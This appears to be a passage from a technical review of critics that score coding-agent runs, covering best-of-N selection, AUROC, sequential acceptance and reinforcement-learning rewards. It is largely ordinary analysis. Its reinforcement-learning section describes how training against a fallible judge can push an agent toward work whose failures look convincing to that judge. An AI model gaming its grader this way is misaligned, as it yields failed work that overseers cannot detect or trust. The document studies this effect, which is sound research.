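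The A in the formula has to be the within-task AUROC. A classifier can raise its pooled AUROC by recognising easy tasks, as in the earlier example of the rule "shorter is better". Iyengar measured both for a language model that scored patches from a coding agent, with 22 runs on each of 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The within-task AUROC was 0.75, slightly below the pooled AUROC of 0.79.

A critic whose AUROC looks weak but useful can still choose runs worse than chance. Wang and colleagues trained one critic only on benchmark runs, with no data from real use, and it had an AUROC of 0.59 on SWE-bench. On the mixed tasks, the run it chose from eight succeeded 45.6% of the time, against 57.9% for a random choice. When it chose from two runs, the figures were 49.2% and 57.8%. If those pairs were random draws from the eight runs, at most 57% of them would contain one success and one failure.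 The loss of 8.6 points then implies an average within-task AUROC of about 0.35 or lower, which means that the critic usually scored a failed run above a successful run of the same task.

### Why more runs make confident errors costlier

For N = 2, the AUROC is all one needs to know about a classifier. For larger N, two classifiers with the same AUROC can give very different results, because only the run with the highest score matters. The probability of success is a sum over the possible scores:

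success = Σ (chance that the highest of N scores is s) × (share of runs scoring s that succeed)

As N grows, the highest score moves towards the top of the scale, so success approaches the success rate of the very highest-scoring runs.

Suppose a task has p = 0.5 and two invented classifiers score its runs. Both give every successful run 0.8 and most failed runs 0.3. The first, Mild, gives the remaining 20% of failed runs 0.8, tying them with the successes. The second, Confident, makes half as many errors, but it gives those 10% of failed runs 0.99, which ranks them above every success. Both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.90.

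| Number of runs | Mild | Confident | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

With Mild, five sixths of the runs that score 0.8 are successes, so the chosen run's success rate levels off at 0.83 as N grows. With Confident, 5% of all runs are failures that outscore every success, so the developer chooses a failure if even one of them is among the N. The probability of avoiding them all is 0.95^N, which falls to 0.44 at 16 runs, so choosing the best of 16 succeeds less often than using a single run.

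Dorner and colleagues prove that this decline can't happen on a single task if the classifier's ROC curve is concave. The ROC curve plots the share of successful runs above a threshold against the share of failed runs above it, as the threshold falls. It is concave when a higher score always goes with an equal or better chance of success. Confident breaks this condition at the top of its scale, which matters most when N is large. Dorner and colleagues also show that you can't predict the results of choosing among many runs from the results of choosing among a few. On one school maths problem, several judges gave almost identical results when choosing among up to three answers, but their results diverged when there were more.

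Nebius saw something similar with real agents. Selection by its critic did not improve steadily with the number of runs. Nebius attributes this to occasional runs unlike the training data that the critic mistakenly scored highly. Sampling more runs made it more likely that one of these would appear. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) also reports that success peaked at five runs and then declined for two of its judging methods. That test covered only 14 tasks, and it chose at random among the runs that the judge had passed, so a few extreme scores can't explain the decline.

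### Accepting the first good run

Best-of-N always costs N runs. A developer can instead score each run as it finishes, accept the first one above a threshold, and start another only if the score is too low. Suppose a share t of successful runs and a share f of failed runs score above the threshold. On one task, without a limit on attempts,

success = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

average number of runs = 1 / (tp + f(1 − p))

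With p = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this rule succeeds 80% of the time and uses two runs on average. Best-of-2 selection with the same pass-or-fail verdicts, which have an AUROC of 0.80, succeeds only 65% of the time. The sequential rule does better because it stops when the first run looks good and can continue past two when neither does. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a concave ROC curve, the sequential rule is never worse than best-of-N at the same average number of runs. It can take longer, though, because the runs have to happen one after another.

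The rule works less well on hard tasks. With p = 0.05 and the same t and f, it takes 4.3 runs on average, and only 17% of the runs it accepts are correct. Retrying also makes the share of accepted runs that are correct lower than a test on single runs would suggest. If half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.05, about 60% of the single runs above the threshold are correct. If the agent retries until a run passes, only 49% of accepted runs are correct, because every hard task eventually contributes an accepted run, usually a wrong one.

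Wrong answers that look right can do harm, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied short programming problems where incomplete tests were used to check the answers. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even with no penalty for computation.

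The sequential rule needs calibrated scores, or at least a threshold tuned on labelled runs. Ranking needs neither, because raising every score without changing their order leaves the same run on top. But raising the scores can push every run over the sequential rule's threshold. With the Overconfident classifier from the first section and a threshold of 0.9, the rule would always accept the first run and do no better than a random choice. If the scores were all too low to reach the threshold, it would never accept a run.

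A threshold can also go out of date when the agent changes. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, trained to score answers, on maths answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. After he reset the threshold so that both Llama models' correct answers passed at the same rate, only 9 did, as expected by chance.

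A judge with a poorly chosen threshold can be worse than no judge. In Iyengar's coding data, when the agent had one attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and there were no others to use instead. With two or more runs, choosing the highest-scoring run beat choosing at random among the runs above a threshold, for every threshold he tested.

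Wang and colleagues report a much better result for the sequential rule. With a threshold of 0.5 and at most eight attempts, their main critic gained 17.7 points over random choice on the mixed tasks, using 1.35 attempts on average. This figure deserves some caution because the critic that ranked runs worse than random also gained 12.9 points under the sequential rule, and it is hard to see how scores that usually favour the failed run could help that much.

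Some sequential rules need no classifier. Nebius reran its agent until it submitted a patch instead of running out of context or hitting another fatal error. About half of its runs ended in a submission. Allowing up to three retries raised this to 80% and added roughly one attempt per task. The rule lifted the success rate of Nebius's own model to about that of GPT-4o.

### Simple rivals

A behavioural classifier needs labelled runs, so it should beat selectors that don't need them. The easiest of these to try is choosing the shortest run. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it tested, but those were single responses from language models, and harder questions also produced longer answers. For agents, the successful run used fewer shell commands in 53% of the CoderForge pairs. At that rate, with two runs and p = 0.5, choosing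 the run with fewer commands would raise success from 50% to about 51.5%. With many runs, the shortest may be one in which the agent crashed or gave up.

Choosing by agreement among patches works better. Agentless, a coding system, removes formatting differences between patches and submits one from the largest group of identical patches. This can succeed even if most runs fail, as long as the failures differ. For example, if three of eight runs produce the same correct patch, that patch wins when the other five are all wrong in different ways, but loses when four of them make the same mistake. *EGSS* (2026) identifies such shared mistakes as a weakness of voting. Voting needs no labels and almost no computation, but it needs several runs before it can choose.

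Tests written by an agent give information about what the code does, which voting and run length do not. However, they may miss the same cases that the patch misses, and unlike a prompted judge, they need a sandbox.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compares several of these selectors on the same task. It takes 16 runs on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two agent models, here called X and Y:

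| Selector | X: tasks solved | Y: tasks solved | Share of the gap recovered (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% | 0%, 0% |
| Agreement among patches | 33.2% | 47.6% | 37%, 31% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% | 38%, 36% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% | 43%, 38% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50.2% | 50%, 41% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% | 62%, 56% |
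| Ceiling | 51.4% | 65.6% | 100%, 100% |

Agreement recovers about a third of the gap at almost no cost, and tests recover only slightly more. In the best method, an agent writes a checklist for the task and a language model uses it to grade each patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the material for judging and GPT-5 did the grading, so some of the gain may come from information those models contain about the right fix.

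Gains are smaller with stronger agents, which leave less room for improvement. *TestGRAD* (2026) compared selectors for three models on SWE-bench Verified, where single runs succeeded about 79% of the time. A prompted judge lowered the success rate by 0 to 0.6 points, and two selectors that filter patches with generated tests raised it by at most 1.2 and 1.4 points. TestGRAD's method, which repeatedly revises its tests, raised it by 4.4 to 5.0 points.

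A prompted judge did a little better in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The average run solved 76.1% of the tasks, the judge's choice solved 78.2%, and the ceiling was 84.4%, so the judge recovered a quarter of the gap. But when the runs come from different models, a random choice is too easy a baseline, because a developer could use the best model every time. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so running all three agents and a judge added 1.4 points over using that model alone.

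## Trained critics and what they add to selection

Since 2024, developers have trained critics that read and judge a coding agent's whole run. The early critics produced large gains, partly because the agents were weak and inconsistent.

### The first critics for coding agents

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 coding tasks with sandboxes and tests, and used them to train an agent and a critic. They trained the critic, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on 2,636 runs, half of them successful. It reads the issue, the run and the patch, and its YES or NO answer is converted to a score in the same way as in the later SWE-RM.

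The agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one run per task. When the critic chose among 8 runs, this rose to 29.8%, and with 16 runs it reached 32.0%. Perfect selection among 16 runs would have reached 42.8%, so the critic achieved about half of the possible gain.

The source of the training runs mattered a great deal. When Pan and colleagues used only runs by GPT-4o and Claude, selection levelled off at about 22%, barely above a single run. Adding runs by the agent that the critic would later judge raised the success rate to about 27% with eight runs. (The 29.8% came from a version that trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged.)

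*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Nebius's 2024 critic. The new critic is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 80,000 runs instead of 21,000. It estimates the chance of success after every action, so it can also score unfinished runs. The training target for each step combines the run's outcome with the critic's own estimates at later steps, which worked better than using the outcome alone.

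Scoring unfinished runs makes one-step lookahead possible. At every step the agent proposes several actions, here four, and the scaffold carries out only the one with the highest score. Zainullina and colleagues compared lookahead with ordinary best-of-N selection on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
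| Best of 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and best of 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The GPT-4o column is more impressive because the critic was not trained on any GPT-4o runs. With only 50 tasks, each task counts for two percentage points. However, the Qwen-based agent also reached 40.8% on all 500 tasks, using 15 runs and eight proposals per step. Its success rate kept rising with the number of runs, without the dips that Nebius reported in 2024.

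Lookahead also raised the critic's average score for failed runs. It chooses the highest-scoring action at every step, which favours actions the critic overrates as well as good ones. Zainullina and colleagues expect that a robust critic would need several rounds of retraining on runs produced this way.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a critic with generated tests and then combined the two. The critic has 14 billion parameters and, like SWE-Gym's, answers YES or NO. A second trained agent writes ten tests for each issue. Only the patches that do best on the project's existing tests can score, and they get a point for each generated test they pass. The coding agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one run. With up to 26 runs to choose from, the critic and the tests each levelled off at 42–43%, while the combination reached 51.0%. A perfect selector would have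 reached 64.4%.

Combining the critic with generated tests helps so much because they make different mistakes. The tests often give the same result for a correct patch and a wrong one. The critic separates candidates better, but its score can depend more on style or on the agent's written thoughts than on the patch. Unlike a critic alone, the combination needs a sandbox for every run.

### Outcome labels from real use

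All of these critics learned mainly from test results. Wang and colleagues wanted a critic for ordinary work, where users talk to the agent and there are often no tests. They used their single-request segments of OpenHands conversations. A user may keep adding corrections and new requests for a long time, so a label for a whole conversation would carry little information about any one piece of work.

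Their simpler outcome label, PR merge, records whether the maintainers merged the pull request. Every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same label, even if the user later threw that segment's code away. Their finer label, code survival, measures how much of a segment's code remained:

survival = (lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines added or modified in those commits)

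If the agent makes two commits (saved sets of changes) in one segment, of 80 and 20 lines, and the merged version keeps 70 lines of the first and 5 of the second, survival is 75/100, or 0.75. The same segment would be a complete success under PR merge.

Both labels are noisy. Code can survive only because nobody noticed a fault in it, or disappear only because the user changed their mind. Wang and colleagues attribute a commit to a segment only when the log clearly shows the agent creating it. This avoids wrong attributions, but it leaves few segments with a survival label, and those may not be typical.

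### Twenty-four behaviours

Wang and colleagues had o3 fill in their checklist of 24 behaviours, which they call rubrics, for every segment so that they could also learn from the unlabelled ones. Thirteen items cover the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine cover the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two cover infrastructure failures. o3 and Claude Opus 4 proposed patterns that distinguish good runs from bad ones, and experts merged and refined these into the list. When filling in the checklist, o3 sees the segment and any reply from the user, but not the outcome.

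Wang and colleagues then compared success rates with and without each behaviour. The table gives the difference in percentage points:

| Behaviour | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
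| Insufficient study of existing code | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| User asked to remove or undo work | n/a | n/a | −13 |

Behaviours that strongly predict failure on benchmarks predict almost nothing in real use, where repeating a failed action is even associated with slightly better outcomes. Noisy labels could be hiding a real effect. Users may also keep code from clumsy runs because they can finish the work themselves.

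The benchmark figures probably overstate how much the behaviours would help with selection. They compare runs on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of each difference. Also, when o3 marks an implementation as incomplete, it is close to judging whether the run succeeded.

### Learning rubrics and outcomes together

The critic starts from a small Qwen model and predicts the 24 rubrics and the outcome together. The training loss includes the rubric error for every segment, but the outcome error only for segments with a labelled outcome. Because few segments have that label, learning to recognise behaviours with many examples, such as insufficient testing or looping, is meant to help the model predict success.

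On held-out segments, the critic reproduced o3's rubric labels with an average AUROC of 0.78. Its AUROC was 0.94 for looping but only 0.66 for tool misuse. These figures measure agreement with o3's labels, which may be wrong. The critic's advantage over o3 is its speed.

About half of the outcome labels for the survival-trained critics are ordinary benchmark labels rather than labels from real use. Wang and colleagues added 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, which have test results, to the 4,266 training segments with survival labels.

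Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on survival, the fraction of a segment's code that survived. The strict version counts a segment as a success only if all of its code survived, the lenient version counts it if at least half did, and the regression version predicts the fraction itself.

### AUROC and selection disagree

To test selection, Wang and colleagues used eight runs per task on SWE-bench Verified and reported results for the 148 mixed-outcome tasks:

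| Critic | AUROC on SWE-bench | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.59 | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| PR merge, no rubrics | 0.64 | 58.5% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| PR merge with rubrics | 0.64 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Survival, no rubrics | 0.62 | 65.3% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| Survival with rubrics, strict | 0.62 | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Survival with rubrics, lenient | 0.66 | 66.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
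| Survival with rubrics, regression | 0.62 | 53.6% | 47.5% | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

The strict version scored 73.8%, 15.9 points above random choice. Two other critics have the same AUROC of 0.62, but one gained 5.7 points and the other lost 12.3. A developer who picked a critic by its AUROC could easily end up with one that makes selection worse.

The likely reason is that these AUROCs pool runs from different tasks. The accompanying precision and recall imply that about 69% of the runs passed, compared with 58% on the mixed tasks, so the AUROCs seem to include tasks on which every run had the same outcome. The best-of-2 results roughly indicate the within-task AUROC. If the pairs were drawn at random from the eight runs, the three critics with a pooled AUROC of 0.62 had within-task AUROCs of about 0.66 (strict), 0.63 (no rubrics) and 0.43 (regression),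 or further from 0.5, which is the same order as their selection results.

Rubrics affected selection more than the choice of outcome label did. They added 10 points to best-of-8 selection when the label was strict survival and 15 points when it was PR merge, while the best critics for the two labels differed by only 1.7 points, or two to three tasks. But rubrics are not sufficient, because the regression version also had them and did no better than the critic trained only on benchmark runs.

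Wang and colleagues also tested the critics on real outcomes. The critic trained only on benchmark runs had an AUROC of 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for PR merge, slightly worse than guessing. The strict version reached 0.69 for survival, and the critic trained on PR merge with rubrics reached 0.58 for merging. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that survival is the better label. But without rubrics, the two labels gave nearly the same result (0.65 and 0.64). The lenient version had an AUROC of only 0.54 on real outcomes although it was among the best at selection on SWE-bench, so a critic that selects well doesn't necessarily predict real outcomes well.

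### Choosing a run or choosing a model

A gain of 15.9 points on 148 tasks equals a gain of 4.7 points over all 500. The same paper's comparison of training lengths shows nearly the same gain, with 77.8% for the critic and 73.2% for random choice, so those figures appear to cover the full benchmark. On the mixed tasks, the critic closed 38% of the gap between random choice and the 100% ceiling. Simple agreement among patches closed a similar share in *Agentic Rubrics*, though with different agents.

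Even the 4.7 points may overstate what the critic can do for a single agent. Four of the eight runs on each task came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues also report selection within each model's runs, and the gains over random choice, in percentage points, look very different:

| Critic | Best of 4, Sonnet only | Best of 4, Opus only | Best of 8, both models |
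|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival, no rubrics | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival with rubrics, strict | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival with rubrics, lenient | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival with rubrics, regression | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The lenient version was no better than chance overall at ranking runs by the same model, but it gained 14.2 points when runs from different models were mixed. The regression version ranked runs by the same model about as well, but it lost 12.3 points on the mixture. This is probably because the lenient version tends to score the stronger model's runs higher, while the regression version scores the weaker model's runs higher. The number of runs doesn't explain the contrast, because the strict version already gained 14.8 points when selecting among four runs from the mixture.

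A preference for one model could produce much of the gain. If the stronger model solves d percentage points more of the 500 tasks than the weaker one, always choosing its runs scores d/2 points higher than choosing at random over the whole benchmark, or 1.69d points higher on the 148 mixed tasks. A difference of 9.4 points between the models would produce the full 15.9-point gain without any ability to rank runs by the same model, and a difference of 5 points would produce about half of it.

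This is an inference from the published figures, which can't confirm it because the sets of tasks differ. The combined set includes tasks that one model always solved and the other never did. On those tasks, choosing the right run is the same as choosing the right model, and the critic may have done so by detecting real faults in the failed runs. Comparing the critic with a rule that always uses the stronger model would test the inference. The same baseline made the prompted judge in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* look less useful.

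Wang and colleagues emphasise that rubrics make the critic more reliable across models, and the table partly supports this. Without rubrics, the survival-trained critic gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs and lost 8.1 on Opus's, while the strict version with rubrics gained on both. But these gains are small. A task with mixed outcomes among one model's four runs is also mixed in the combined set, so each model has at most 148 such tasks. Over all 500 tasks, the strict version therefore gained at most 1.2 points for Sonnet and 0.8 for Opus. A developer who runs a single agent should expect a gain closer to these than to 15.9 points.

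### Saving attempts and choosing training data

The strict version, which accepts the first run with a score above 0.5, raised the success rate by 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts than best-of-8 selection. The version without rubrics raised it by 19.1 points but needed 1.76 attempts on average instead of 1.35. Rubrics therefore saved about 0.4 attempts per task here, but they don't explain the higher success rate. The attempts again came from both Claude models, so a preference for one of them may again explain part of the gain.

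A critic can also choose examples for an agent to imitate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training segments | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Survival of 1 | 252 | 50.4% |

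The model trained on segments chosen by the critic solved six more tasks than the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. The model trained on segments chosen using real survival labels solved 19 more than the original. In practice, a critic's main advantage over real labels would be that it can score unlabelled segments and so supply a much larger training set. The experiment didn't test this because it kept all three training sets the same size.

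### Critics that score single actions

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, apply lookahead to agents that answer questions by searching for documents. At each step the agent proposes several actions, each a search query or a final answer, and a critic picks one. The critic learns from judgements of individual actions, which avoids a weakness of outcome labels. If an agent searches badly but still gives the right answer from memory, an outcome label counts the bad searches as good ones.

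The critic improved agents that search repeatedly, on both general and medical questions. On medical questions, it made some simpler methods worse, including one that searches only once. A critic trained on runs by Llama-3.1-8B also slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions, from 76.8% to 78.1%, with no new training for GPT-4o-mini.

Coding agents have improved much since Nebius's experiments, and checking every action now seems to waste computation. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) worked with two models from that year, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their critic, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, first scores the action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the critic chooses among them.

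To train the critic, Zou and colleagues sampled competing actions at 6,000 steps and carried them out to see what happened. GPT-5.6 then graded about 30,000 actions with the results in view. The critic learned to predict these grades before the action takes place. The results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with cost relative to an ordinary run, were:

| Method | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: cost | DeepSeek: solved | DeepSeek: cost |
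|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of 3 runs, judged by the agent's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Untrained small model, every action | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Untrained small model, doubtful actions only | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Trained critic, doubtful actions only | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Ceiling for 3 runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

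For DeepSeek, the trained critic did as well as selecting among three complete runs, at about a quarter of the cost. The true cost is slightly higher, because Zou and colleagues count the small critic as free. The 1.7-point gain for MiniMax is uncertain, because the spread reported for runs without a critic is ±1.4 and Zou and colleagues tuned the threshold for doubtful actions on 202 of the tasks used to measure the gain. They used a single fixed threshold for DeepSeek, so tuning is less of a concern there.

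Most of the gain did not depend on training. The same small model, untrained, already provided 1.5 of the 1.7 points for MiniMax and 1.0 of the 1.7 for DeepSeek. Training mainly reduced the number of checks, from 12.6% of MiniMax's steps to 3.4%. One trained version checked only about one action in every five runs and still gained 1.5 points, so either a few decisions have a very large effect on success or differences of this size are mostly noise.

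The timing of the checks may matter too. In a preliminary experiment with MiniMax as its own judge, checking only the closing phase of each run gave 76.6%, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%, slightly below the rate without checks. Each figure comes from a single pass over the benchmark, so this is only weak evidence that decisions near submission are the most important to check.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports far larger gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points for six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its small critics join a run partway through and give the agent written criticism. Training the critics mattered much more here, as imitating critiques by larger models added 1.2 to 14.4 points over an untrained critic of the same size. Further training on preferences between critiques added 0.6 to 5.0 points. The training tasks came from the same repositories as the test tasks, so the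 critics may have learned about those codebases. The criticism also gives the agent new ideas, so the gains are a poor measure of how well the critics predict success.

### A critic that writes out its reasons

A developer cannot check the judgement behind a bare score. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write an analysis of a run before giving a verdict. They used runs from CoderForge-Preview. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed runs on the same issue and explained what made the difference. The critic learned to imitate these explanations for 10,390 runs. Hu and Chong then used reinforcement learning on about 109,000 more runs, rewarding the critic whenever its verdict matched the test result.

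On 43,445 runs of held-out tasks, the critic's accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. However, 66% of these runs had passed, so always answering YES would have matched the critic's accuracy after imitation. The final critic correctly classified 85% of the successes and 64% of the failures, which gives its YES-or-NO verdicts a pooled AUROC of about 0.75.

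The results varied by the source of the tasks. On tasks from R2E-Gym, the final critic was right 62% of the time, below the 68% it would have scored by always answering YES. Every run came from one agent, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B, so Hu and Chong couldn't measure how well the critic judges other agents' runs.

Hu and Chong haven't yet tested the critic on selection or checked whether its written reasons are sound. A plain YES or NO would also leave many ties in best-of-N selection, so the developer would have to choose among the approved runs at random. Training the critic took a lot of compute, since the reinforcement learning alone ran on 128 processors for about 22 days.

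## Using predicted success as a reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in response to every run in a group, so an error in any run's score can affect how the agent behaves later. Best-of-N selection is affected only by errors that change which run scores highest.

### From scores to advantages

In GRPO, the agent makes a group of runs on the same task, often 8 or 16. The training procedure turns each run's reward into an advantage:

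advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose an agent makes four runs, of which two pass the tests. The next table gives the advantages with the true rewards (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and with a judge that makes one mistake:

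| Run | True outcome | Advantage with true rewards | Judge wrongly passes run 3 | Judge wrongly fails run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 | pass | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 3 | fail | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | fail | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

One mistake by the judge changes the advantage of every run in the group. If the judge wrongly marks run 3 as a success, training reinforces that run's actions as strongly as those of the two real successes, and it reinforces the real successes less than it should.

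A judge's mistake does more harm when all the runs have the same true outcome. If all four runs fail, true rewards give every run an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the judge wrongly passes one of them, that run gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the whole update is noise. This is common on hard tasks. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failed runs has a 56% chance of passing at least one in a group of 16 failures.

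### Errors at a fixed rate

Training can still work with an unreliable judge if its mistakes are unrelated to how the agent works. Let a be the share of failed runs that the judge wrongly passes, b the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails, and p the agent's true probability of success. The expected reward then has the same form as the earlier formula for wrong labels:

expected reward = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

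Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and the agent can approach a task in two ways, one of which succeeds 40% of the time and the other 60%. The expected rewards are 0.48 and 0.62. The difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, but the better approach still gets the higher reward, as it does whenever a + b is less than 1. The difference is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which for pass-or-fail verdicts equals 2A − 1, where A is the within-task AUROC. A judge with an AUROC of 0.75 therefore preserves half of the difference.

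Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges both the remaining signal and the noise, so the agent needs more runs to learn the same amount. By a rough estimate from the correlation between predicted and true outcomes, these error rates double the number of runs needed when p is 0.5 and multiply it by about 4.5 when p is 0.1. In the second case, two thirds of the runs that the judge passes are failures.

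The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same whatever the agent learns to do. Suppose that one way of working succeeds 50% of the time, with a and b both 0.1. Another succeeds only 40% of the time, but its failures look convincing, so a is 0.5 while b is still 0.1. The expected reward is 0.50 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Training will then move the agent towards the second approach, even though it succeeds less often, and using more runs will make this shift more reliable.

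### How much calibration matters

GRPO compares runs only within a group, so adding the same amount to every score makes no difference, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. The three invented classifiers from the first section, which scored five attempts at one task, give these advantages:

| Run | Hidden tests | True rewards | Mixed | Overconfident | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
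| 1 | pass | +0.82 | +1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | pass | +0.82 | +0.58 | +0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | pass | +0.82 | −0.66 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | fail | −1.22 | +0.17 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | fail | −1.22 | −1.49 | −1.41 | 0 |

The Overconfident predictor has the worst calibration of the three, but it never trains the agent in the wrong direction here. The Flat predictor provides no training signal, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

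Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated score produces, on average, the same update as the true outcomes. Flat is a counterexample. The argument holds only if the score also captures every difference between runs that affects their chance of success, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. Calibration errors do matter when they vary within a group, for example if a critic is overconfident about long runs and underconfident about short ones. They also matter when a developer adds the score to another reward, because the spread of the scores then determines how much they influence the combined reward.

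Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between continuous scores. Overconfident's scores range only from 0.95 to 0.99, yet its advantages are as large as Mixed's. If these differences are random, GRPO still makes full-sized updates based on them.

### SWE-RM as selector and reward

SWE-RM, the 30-billion-parameter critic that outputs YES or NO, is the best-documented critic used both to select runs and to provide a reward for training. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 runs by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and used tests to label them. About 100,000 of the runs were usable. Training on them took about 20 hours on four servers with H100 processors.

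The amount of training data and its balance of successes and failures both affected calibration more than selection. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 runs, but the calibration error fell from 0.137 with 25,000 runs to 0.067 with 100,000. A critic trained with one success per eight failures selected almost as well among 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max as a critic trained with two successes per failure (70.6% compared with 71.0%), but its calibration error was much higher (0.541 compared with 0.121).

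A critic's context window also has to be large enough to hold the whole run. In one of the paper's tests, only 12.5% of the runs fit in a window of 32,000 tokens, the size earlier critics used, while all of them fit in a window of 256,000 tokens. The larger window raised the success rate of the selected runs from 67.4% to 74.4%.

The final critic made large gains in selection among 32 runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares it with the critic from SWE-Gym and with two selectors from DeepSWE, a 2025 coding agent:

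| Selector | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: solved | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: AUROC | Qwen3-Coder-Max: solved | Qwen3-Coder-Max: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 51.6% | n/a | 67.0% | n/a |
| SWE-Gym critic | 51.2% | 0.776 | 65.4% | 0.752 |
| DeepSWE critic | 53.2% | 0.758 | 66.2% | 0.740 |
| DeepSWE generated tests | 54.6% | n/a | 67.6% | n/a |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 0.783 | 74.6% | 0.768 |

Selecting runs with SWE-RM improved the weaker agent's result by 10.4 points and the stronger one's by 7.6. The SWE-Gym critic's AUROC, pooled over all 500 tasks, was nearly the same as SWE-RM's, but selecting runs with it gave slightly worse results than using a single run.

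Part of SWE-RM's advantage comes from having been trained on runs by the same agents, the two Qwen3-Coder models. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two agents it had not been trained on, in a different scaffold and with eight runs per task. Selecting runs with SWE-RM raised the success rate from 58.6% to 61.6% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and from 64.5% to 67.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B. Perfect selection would have reached 76.2% and 78.6%. The gains are smaller partly because there were fewer runs to choose from, but a critic used as a reward will also have to score runs unlike those it was trained on, because training changes the agent.

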